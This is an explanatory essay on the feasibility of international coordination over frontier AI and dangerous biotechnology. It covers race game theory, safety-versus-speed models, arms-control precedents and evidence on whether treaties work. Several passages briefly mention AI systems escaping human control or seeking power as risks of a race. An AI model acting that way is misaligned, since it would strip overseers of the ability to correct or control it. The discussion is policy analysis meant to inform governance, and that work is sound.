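# International coordination on AI and biotechnology: feasibility and the historical record

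## What coordination would mean, and how to judge whether it is feasible

International coordination on AI and biotechnology means attempts by governments, companies and scientific bodies in different countries to agree on limits, safeguards or shared practices for technologies whose dangers cross borders. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Dangerous biotechnology means biological research, products or services that could help cause an epidemic or comparable mass harm, by accident or on purpose. Examples include an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily and the sale of made-to-order DNA to someone who wants to rebuild a pathogen. In both fields, the parties that would have to agree compete for sales, scientific credit or military advantage, and whoever moves first often gains, so it is an open question whether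 they can hold back together.

National law alone leaves gaps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives three reasons why researchers want international rules for AI. The chips that train advanced models come from a global supply chain, so a government that wants to check how others use them needs foreign help. A model can cause harm outside the country where it was built. Competing governments may also neglect safety for fear of falling behind. The arguments about borders and competition apply to biology too, since a pathogen that escapes from one laboratory can infect people anywhere. Some of the doubt about coordination comes from disagreement over how severe the harm from AI could be. The review lists cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of human control among the risks, and notes that experts disagree about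 how likely or how near loss of control is.

### Why AI and biotechnology belong in one question

AI and biotechnology are both dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer fix them or an intruder exploit them, and the skills for making a vaccine overlap with those for growing a pathogen. Banning either field entirely would lose its benefits, so any rule has to distinguish between uses. Both technologies also advance fast enough to make a carefully drafted rule obsolete.

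The differences between AI and biotechnology matter just as much. Training a frontier model takes chips, data centres and electricity on a scale that only a few companies can afford. Inspectors can find and count that much hardware, and suppliers can withhold it. A laboratory capable of dangerous biology costs far less, may occupy part of an ordinary building, and can look like any other laboratory from outside. Frontier AI therefore looks like the easier case in terms of the number of actors, the cost of entry and the visibility of facilities.

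Military value and commercial reward make AI harder to limit than biotechnology. Germs make poor weapons for most armies because they act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them. AI has uses across the armed forces, and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Biotechnology is also a large industry, but only a small part of its work could start an epidemic, so limits on that part would leave most of the business alone. In frontier AI, by contrast, the models that worry regulators are usually the products companies most want to sell.

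Whether AI has few actors depends on the kind of AI. Lamberth and Scharre think AI is too widespread for non-proliferation, which means keeping a capability from spreading to more holders without necessarily taking it from those who have it. They are referring to all military AI, much of which runs on modest hardware. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, a much smaller group. That group may not stay small, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result.

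### Four kinds of problem

A coordination problem, in the broad sense used here, is any situation in which parties acting separately end up worse off than they could by acting together. These problems have quite different structures. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) explained that deflecting asteroids, eradicating polio, setting international time and slowing climate change each call for different incentives and different actors.

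International time is close to pure coordination, and so is the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Drivers care little whether they keep left or right as long as everyone does the same, and a driver who breaks the rule puts themselves in danger. A common format for reporting AI accidents would work similarly. Companies might disagree over whose format to adopt, but once they had settled on one, few would gain by leaving it.

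A ban on watering gardens during a drought poses a different problem. Every household prefers a full reservoir to an empty one, but each does best if it waters at night while its neighbours abstain. This is cooperation under temptation to cheat. A household that waters anyway is free riding, which means it benefits from others' restraint without contributing. Distrust can do as much damage as the temptation to cheat. Barrett observes in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that countries are tempted to free ride on emissions cuts, but also that each may refuse to cut without assurance that others will.

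The structure of a coordination problem depends on how contributions combine as well as on incentives. With climate change, the outcome depends on total effort, so large emitters matter a great deal and small ones hardly matter. Anomaly (2009), in his review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, remarks that Monaco and Montenegro could stay out of a climate agreement without much effect. With polio eradication, the weakest participant decides the outcome, because a single country where the virus survives can reinfect the rest. With asteroid defence, one capable country could do the job for everyone.

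Experiments suggest that weakest-participant problems can persist even when everybody wants the same thing. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus 2020) describes a game in which each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7, and the lowest level anyone picks limits what all can earn. If everyone picks 7, each earns 130. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns only 10, and picking 1 guarantees 70. If everyone else picks 7, no player can gain by picking a lower number. Yet over repeated rounds the average choice fell below 2 and the lowest came close to 1. Caparrós and Finus attribute this decline to the possibility of mistakes. Any one player's mistake can reduce what the others earn, and the higher the number, the more ways there are for somebody to fall short of it. In other experiments, groups did better when they could exclude members, or when organisers paid for effort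 or lowered its cost.

The game also assumes that all players have the same costs and benefits, but countries differ. When they do, the country that wants or can afford the least protection sets the level for all, and the others may have to pay it to do more. Caparrós and Finus call this further step "cooperation" and use "coordination" for the simpler task of settling on an outcome that already suits everyone.

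Knowing where the danger lies can also change the kind of problem governments face. If every government knew that a catastrophe would follow once emissions crossed a definite line, a large emitter that trusted enough others to do their part would want to do its own, since its effort would prevent the disaster. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* summarises work by Barrett and Dannenberg showing that the temptation to cheat returns when nobody knows where the line is. Nobody has located such a line for frontier AI, so an appeal to shared fear of catastrophe is less persuasive than it would be if the danger point were known.

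Frontier AI and biotechnology combine several of these kinds of problem. The race to release a better model is a case of temptation. The overall pace of that race depends on total effort, so an agreement could leave out small developers but could hardly leave out the United States or China. Whether a dangerous model or virus escapes depends on the most careless holder.

### What makes one problem simpler than another

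People who doubt that past agreements hold lessons for AI often say that those agreements dealt with a simpler problem. "Simpler" may mean that fewer actors were involved. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the United States and the Soviet Union managed very complicated arms treaties, partly because only two parties had to agree. "Simpler" may also mean that compliance was easier to check. A government can photograph a missile silo from a satellite, but it can learn little about software from outside. Closer inspection requires access, and the access that reassures one side may expose the other's weaknesses, a trade-off that Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

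Cheap substitutes also make coordination easier. Barrett attributes the success of the ozone treaty, and the failure of the first climate treaty with binding targets, to the incentives that their drafters wrote into them. Anomaly finds this plausible but asks why governments wrote such different treaties in the first place. Part of his answer is that industry had inexpensive replacements for the chemicals that destroy ozone but nothing so cheap for fossil fuels. The objection applies to other treaties too. A treaty may have succeeded because it was well designed or because the problem was easy, and readers cannot tell which from its text alone.

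Finally, cheating may bring smaller gains. Armies gave up little when they agreed not to use bullets that leave glass in the body. Governments have widely renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this difference to military value and conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. That is discouraging for AI and fairly encouraging for biological weapons. But a problem can be easy in one respect and hard in another. Few armies want biological weapons, but a great many laboratories could grow the germs for them. Nuclear weapons present the opposite problem, because only a few states have them and each values them highly.

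### The range of instruments

"Coordination" may call to mind a treaty with inspectors. Governments and companies have many other instruments, and these differ greatly in what they demand.

| Instrument | What the parties do | What it chiefly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Share research and joint assessments of risk | Trust that sharing will not help a rival |
| Voluntary pledges | Announce limits or precautions of their own | Reputation and pressure at home |
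| Incident channels | Warn one another of accidents and ask about suspicious events | Someone who answers, and believes the caller |
| Technical standards | Use the same tests, terms and safety procedures | Expertise, and agreement on whose method to use |
| Binding limits | Accept a legal ban or ceiling on an activity | A clear line and a reason to stay behind it |
| Inspection | Admit outsiders to sites, records or equipment | Protection of military and commercial secrets |
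| Joint control | Run the riskiest work in a shared institution | Willingness to give up a separate lead |

Real agreements mix these. A framework convention, for example, begins with general duties and adds specific ones later through separate protocols. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a scheme in which an international body would certify that countries meet AI safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, which would give countries a commercial reason to meet a technical standard.

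Whether an agreement is legally binding is a poor guide to its strength. Lamberth and Scharre argue that legal status has made little difference to whether arms control succeeds. They note that informal limits on missile exports have worked, while armies used poison gas in the First World War despite legal commitments not to. The strength of a binding agreement also depends on what it requires. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, in the Harvard International Review, explains that the Paris climate agreement requires countries to submit emissions targets but does not legally require them to meet those targets.

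Advocates of modest steps hope that these will lead to stronger ones, and arms control offers some support for this. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the campaign against land mines probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible. But stronger steps do not automatically follow, and weak pledges can let governments look active while they carry on as before.

Whether coordination is feasible depends on the measure proposed and on what counts as success. Lamberth and Scharre call a total ban on military AI unworkable but think limits on particular uses are possible. Rivals who would never accept a ceiling on training may still agree to an emergency telephone line, and a working telephone line is little evidence that a ceiling would hold. Parties may also sign an agreement and then break it, or comply with it without reducing the danger. Partial success counts too, since an agreement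 that some parties break may still prevent a good deal of harm.

### Five tests

States first need a reason to hold back. No world government can compel a great power to keep its word, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to join and keep it, given what the others do. Lamberth and Scharre weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes the danger that it will destabilise relations between states. They also stress reciprocity, the fear that others will answer in kind. The political scientist James Morrow, whose study they cite, examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. His evidence comes from combat, where retaliation is quick and visible, but retaliation in secret research may be slow and hard to see.

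Participation means that enough of the parties that matter join and stay. A state party is a country that has ratified or acceded to a treaty and is therefore legally bound by it. A long list of state parties proves little if their duties are light. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, citing Hovi and colleagues, gives three separate requirements for an effective climate treaty: countries need incentives to ratify deep commitments, to remain members and to comply. AI presents a further difficulty because private companies build most of the models, so a government can keep its promises only to the extent that it can control those companies.

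Detecting violations depends on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties comply. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on verification. The amount of evidence needed varies with the stakes. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions require no formal inspections. A few hidden mines would not change the balance of power, though a hidden AI project might.

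Response covers what happens after someone cheats. Enforcement means imposing penalties on a party that breaks an agreement or stays outside it, and Barrett considers the international system particularly bad at it. The gravest case is breakout, a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. The response window is the time others have to act before the violation becomes decisive. If discovery takes longer than that, the threat to resume the race will not deter anyone. Responding too hastily is also dangerous, so a workable response needs some way to tell an accident from a breach. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and both sides abandoned the restraint they had shown over bombing cities.

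Adaptation is the hardest test for agreements on fast-moving technology. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but the wording technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by prohibiting weapons designed to blind, whatever their power. Limits on AI training compute are vulnerable to it, because more efficient methods let developers reach the same capability while staying below the threshold. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have state parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. A treaty that needed fresh ratification for each change could hardly keep up, so its drafters would have to decide at the outset who may change the threshold and how.

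## Why competitors race even when all would prefer restraint

Two governments can both want a slower AI race and still run a fast one. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard accounts of this: the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. They call for different remedies, so it matters which one the competition over frontier AI resembles.

### Two games and their remedies

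In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both fare worse if they both confess than if they both stay quiet. Two countries deciding whether to race can face the same incentives. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is country A's payoff.

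| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A earns 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A earns 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and earn 1 each instead of the 3 each they would earn by both holding back. Trust does not help, because A gains by racing even when A is certain that B will hold back. The remedy is enforcement, and in this table any penalty for racing larger than 2 would make holding back the better choice.

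The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The first table becomes a stag hunt if a system built in haste also endangers the country that built it, so that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
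| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races, so it needs assurance about B. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If being left behind were worth −2 to A instead of 0, that threshold would rise to 75%. Suspicious countries can therefore end up racing even when neither is tempted to cheat. Verification is useful in both games, but good evidence may be enough by itself in the stag hunt, while in the prisoner's dilemma somebody also has to act on that evidence.

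### When retaliation works

Rivals usually face the same choice repeatedly, which gives each a way to punish the other. Take the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above and suppose that each country holds back until it discovers cheating, then races for good. Let d be the weight a country gives to the next period, so that with d at 0.9 a payoff next period counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now. Let k be the number of periods before the other side detects the cheating and answers it. A cheat earns 5 for k periods and 1 ever after, worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d) in total. Steady restraint is worth 3/(1 − d). Restraint therefore lasts if

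d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The value of d must be at least 0.5 when the response to a violation comes after one period, and at least about 0.84 when it takes four. Slow detection therefore requires far more patience, which a government facing an election or a company short of money may not have.

This reasoning assumes that the others can retaliate later. If a breakout gives the cheat a lead that can never be countered, it keeps earning 5, and restraint is not the better choice however patient it is. If the breakout might fail, let q be the chance that it succeeds before anyone responds. The condition becomes (1 − q)d^k ≥ 0.5. With detection after one period and a one-in-four chance of success, d must be at least 0.67. If the chance of success is above one half, the threat of retaliation cannot sustain restraint, however patient the competitors are.

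Some models of AI competition end when one team wins, so the losers have no further round in which to punish it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes a race in which teams choose each round between a safe, slow method and an unsafe, fast one until one team completes a fixed number of steps. The danger of a disaster may still deter the winner from skipping precautions. The chance of disaster rises each time it skips them, and a disaster wipes out the gains of those who took the risk.

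### Safety against speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival that succeeds is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

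A team that trims its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Teams settle where these two effects balance. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and each team's capability lies between 0 and μ. Adding teams or increasing enmity reduces safety. A wider range of capability increases it, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins.

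Applying the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four chosen cases gives the following chances of disaster.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

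Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is known, danger arises whenever the top two teams are close, because the leader skips precautions that would let the second team overtake it. The last row of the table shows an exception, in which open knowledge is safer than private knowledge because enmity is low and teams differ little in skill. More teams generally mean more risk, but adding teams can reduce it when each knows only its own capability and the range of capability is wide.

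This does not necessarily count against arms control, which depends on rivals learning about each other, because the information in the model concerns how capable a rival is, while verification concerns whether it is keeping to an agreed limit. Inspectors could in principle confirm compliance while revealing little about capability, though in practice they may learn about both. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder building trust, which they suggest as one way to reduce enmity.

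Their model assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. It adds a measure of decisiveness, m, which sets how much a lead in performance improves the odds of winning. A state that leads by half a point wins about 62 per cent of the time when m is 1 and about 95 per cent of the time when m is 6.

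Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then improves the chance of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether open information makes the race safer. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. In one worked case, with enmity at 0.9 and capability ranging up to 1.44, open information was the more dangerous condition only when m, the measure of decisiveness, was above about 6. The warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies chiefly to races in which a small lead decides the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that safety falls further when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each side's precautions partly protect the other and both are tempted to free ride.

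Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with two Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would consider itself beaten. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the country built missiles faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would probably have calmed that race, but it sped up the satellite race. The launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, which pushed the United States to hurry its own satellite programme. These examples are suggestive, but they are weak evidence that the model is correct because they were chosen to illustrate it. The satellite race also put few people outside the programmes in danger, whereas the models concern disasters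 that affect everyone.

The atomic bomb is a better example of the point about decisiveness. American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing work on nuclear fission while a bomb seemed remote. By 1942 the US and British governments thought a bomb was achievable, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing 0.4 per cent of US national income. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

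### Is there a decisive prize?

The case for racing depends on what the winner gets. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the belief that the first country to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task, would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. If such an advantage is possible, a successful breakout ends the game because the losers can't retaliate. Otherwise they can catch up and retaliate, and the reasoning about repeated games applies again.

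Leading the race in AI may not let a competitor dominate its rivals, for several reasons. A large lead might allow domination where a slight one would not. Catching up may be easier than leading, because a follower can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, or steal the better model. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five withstands a determined state. A rival that feared defeat could sabotage or bomb data centres. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which factories take time to build.

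The main counter-argument is that AI may come to speed up AI research, quickly turning a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make everyone, including the leading country, more likely to lose control of their systems. That makes winning less appealing, but it does not rule out a runaway lead. Even if world domination is doubtful, a company can still win customers, and an army can still gain an edge, by being first.

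American models appear to be about 7 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), citing Emberson (2026). Such comparisons can cover only models that outsiders can test, so they provide little information about secret work. How much a seven-month lead matters also depends on the pace of progress, since models that far apart could be similar or differ greatly in ability. In the race models, a close contest is the dangerous case if a small lead decides the outcome. Otherwise, two rivals this close may have little reason to fear sudden defeat.

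The gap also affects what the two sides could trade. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the international nuclear agency, models a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, whether it prevents a race depends on the size of the gap.

### Do leaders think the danger is theirs too?

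The prospect of a shared disaster restrains leaders only if they expect it to affect them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as science fiction. They quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as an example of the racing mood. The slogan is poor evidence of what Trump privately believes, but it describes a contest in which only losing is dangerous. Such a contest is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the stag hunt.

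The experts whom leaders might consult disagree about the danger of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Most thought it less likely than not, and power-seeking AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. The danger of nuclear weapons was much plainer. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, according to Finke, who attributes states' willingness to admit nuclear inspectors to this kind of fear.

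Even a leader who accepts the danger may race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this is enmity at or near its maximum. Warnings about AI will not persuade a leader who thinks a rival's victory would be as terrible as losing control of AI. Such a leader would need some assurance about what the rival could do with a lead.

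### The argument over whether racing is rational

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a country's own interest, even if it cares about nobody else. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and lone restraint 0. They cut mutual racing to 1 because haste increases the risk of preventive war, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and AI escaping human control, among other dangers. They cut racing alone to 3 because they doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage. They raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would bring benefits such as joint safety research and less risk of military escalation. These changes turn the game into a stag hunt, in which a country does better to show restraint if the other does too, and to race if the other races.

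After the first change, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. After the second, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back. Only the third makes restraint the better reply. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but that ranking depends on cooperation working as hoped. The paper counts verification and enforcement as forms of cooperation and leaves open how likely governments are to achieve it. Someone who doubts that rivals can check each other's AI work therefore has reason to doubt the final table.

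A stronger argument for speed is that safety researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value when nobody is willing to stop after a bad result. Competition can also draw resources away from safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI failed to give its safety team the computing power it had promised.

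The best reply to them is that a country cannot choose for its rival. In every table above, racing is the better response to a rival that will race regardless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety and then let it negotiate from strength. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which is mainly about how long each side has to answer a secret breakout, makes the reply more precise. In its model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, so one side can pause alone only for a limited time. If the follower keeps racing, rules that make the leader's own work safer can raise the risk to the world, because they slow the leader late in the race and let the follower catch up when the systems are most powerful. These results depend on assumed figures, including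 that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. But Gan also finds that mutual racing remains a stable outcome even where an agreement could work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic and warn that racing makes the rival more likely to race. In 2025 they saw little sign of a true race, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. A year later Rendall and colleagues still found no public evidence that China was trying to reach superintelligence first, and noted that the United States had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. They also doubt that the United States would use a lead to improve safety, or that China would do nothing while it was overtaken.

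The reply is a good argument against one country stopping alone and indefinitely, but a much weaker one for racing against a rival whose intentions are unknown. Racing may provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back. The evidence about China comes mostly from public statements and visible spending, and a secret project would not appear in either.

### How competition differs in biotechnology

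Scientists also race, usually for credit. The first laboratory to publish a discovery gets most of the recognition, so each has a reason to hurry and perhaps to skip a precaution. But the prize is small and laboratories compete again for the next discovery, so funders, journals and universities can punish carelessness later. The same opportunity to punish later makes retaliation work in the repeated game.

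Profit creates a more familiar dilemma. A company that turns away a suspicious order for DNA may lose the sale to a less careful competitor. A government can remove much of the temptation to fill such orders by imposing the same rule on every seller in its territory, but it cannot bind sellers abroad. The fear of permanent defeat that drives arguments about AI is largely missing here, because no DNA company expects a single sale to bring it global dominance.

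Secret weapons programmes are a closer parallel to the AI race. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons work in closed cities that most maps left out. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said that the possibility of the United States catching up encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety, even though the United States had officially renounced biological weapons in 1969. One of the Soviet laboratories caused an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk that, Emery-Xu and colleagues report, killed more than 100 Soviet citizens.

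Because a pathogen can infect the side that releases it, a government gains less by racing alone than it would with many other weapons. The contest is therefore more like a stag hunt, in which credible evidence that others have stopped might persuade a government to stop too. But that evidence would have to cover a growing number of laboratories, and assurances between two governments would leave out most of the people who could eventually do dangerous work. One aim of synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, is to reduce the hands-on skill needed to make new biological agents, and the cost of reading genomes was halving in less than two years when Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote.

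## How well international treaties work on average

Governments that want to escape a race often turn to treaties, and more than 250,000 treaties exist. The broadest attempt to measure whether they change what countries do is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Its evidence for that conclusion is fairly good for trade but much thinner for the subjects closest to AI and biotechnology.

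### How the review worked

In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Steven Hoffman, the lawyer who led the study, describes ten years of work. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that used statistics to estimate a treaty's effects.

The team had published its method in advance in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016). A study qualified if it measured the effect of international law on health or on the social conditions that shape health, including armed conflict, poverty, human rights and trade. The plan would have included agreements between only two states, but the finished review covered only treaties involving more than two countries, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers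 by Poirier and Hoffman.

The meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies, included 82 of the 224 studies. Hoffman and colleagues call these the higher-quality studies. Co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the criterion was whether a study reported its results in enough detail. They supplied 199 estimates for 53 treaties. The reviewers rated only two of the 82 studies as being at serious risk of bias. The most common problems were missing data and confounding, which occurs when another factor affects both a country's decision to join a treaty and the outcome.

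The studies measured different things, such as trade flows, torture and emissions. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is conventionally enough to rule out chance. A Z-statistic can show whether treaties in a field have a detectable effect, but not how large it is, which a government deciding whether to negotiate would also want to know. An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives the same Z-statistic as an estimate of 20 with a standard error of 10. The 2016 plan had proposed measuring size by dividing the difference between groups by the spread of outcomes, with 0.2 counting as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one.

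### Results by field

Trade and finance was the only field in which treaties made measurable progress towards their aims. The table combines that result with treaty counts from *More harm than good*, a report on the study in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. Penalties counted as enforcement here include financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body.

| Field | Treaties evaluated | Treaties with enforcement | Measurable progress towards aims |
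|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security | 28 | 0 | No |

Poirier and Hoffman report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed most world trade before the World Trade Organization replaced it, had two of the largest intended effects on social and civil liberties, by reducing child labour and easing migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results of any treaty in their review, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. That might explain why such treaties fail to help, but it does not by itself show that signing one makes a government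 behave worse.

"No measurable progress" could mean that the treaties did nothing, that good and bad results cancelled out, or that researchers had too little data to detect a benefit. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge the last possibility, writing that many treaties outside trade either have not worked or lack rigorous study. The original paper's title therefore makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports on, for example, the environment, where there were only five treaties to examine.

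The review also compared four kinds of treaty provision. Transparency provisions require countries to share information, oversight provisions allow monitoring, complaint procedures settle grievances, and enforcement provisions impose penalties. Outside trade and finance, the first three did not improve results, and only enforcement showed potential to do so. But only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement provisions, and both were environmental. With so few cases, the comparison cannot separate the effect of penalties from that of anything else the two treaties had in common.

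The timing of treaties' effects complicates the finding about enforcement. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that studies found the largest effects when they measured change from signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. He and his colleagues infer that negotiation itself changes behaviour by exposing officials to shared expectations, but governments may also sign when they have already begun to change course. Penalties normally apply only once a treaty is in force, so the timing is hard to reconcile with the finding about enforcement unless penalties work mostly because governments anticipate them.

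### Why cause is hard to establish

Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to treaties, as they assign patients in a drug trial. They have to compare countries that chose to join with countries that did not, or compare the same countries before and after joining, and both comparisons can mislead.

Countries often join treaties that they would have kept anyway. Suppose that members of a human rights treaty would have scored 70 out of 100 without it and non-members score 50. If the treaty adds 5 points, members score 75 and the gap is 25, which makes the treaty look five times as powerful as it is. The error can also run the other way, because governments tend to write treaties about serious problems. If members would have scored only 40 without the treaty, the same 5-point benefit leaves them at 45, still below the non-members, and the treaty appears to do harm. (These figures are invented.)

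Political scientists have argued over this problem in the case of a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which made the promise tended to keep it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the promise mainly attracted countries already inclined to keep their payments open. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had made the promise with similar ones that had not. They still found a substantial effect, according to PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research. Such matching improves on a raw comparison, but it cannot account for differences that researchers are unable to observe, such as a government's private intentions.

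Near-universal treaties are also hard to evaluate because there are almost no non-members to compare members with. Every UN member except the United States, for example, has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Researchers can instead project the pre-treaty trend forward and check whether later figures depart from it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* uses this approach for cigarette consumption. With this method, however, researchers may mistake the effects of other changes at about the same time for effects of the treaty.

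Trade treaties have these problems too. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) find that hegemons, or dominant powers, encourage other countries to make treaties, and that treaties tend to come before growth in trade between pairs of countries. This order is consistent with treaties increasing trade, but also with a dominant power first bringing countries under its influence, which then leads to both the treaties and the trade.

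### Compliance and depth

A simpler measure of success is whether countries obey the treaties they sign. They mostly do, and the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took this as a reason for optimism. In the early 1990s they argued that most breaches result from ambiguous treaties, a lack of money or officials, or the time needed to make changes, rather than from calculated cheating. They proposed clarifying the rules, exchanging information and helping countries that struggle to comply. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes their view that writing deterrent sanctions into treaties is "largely a waste of time".

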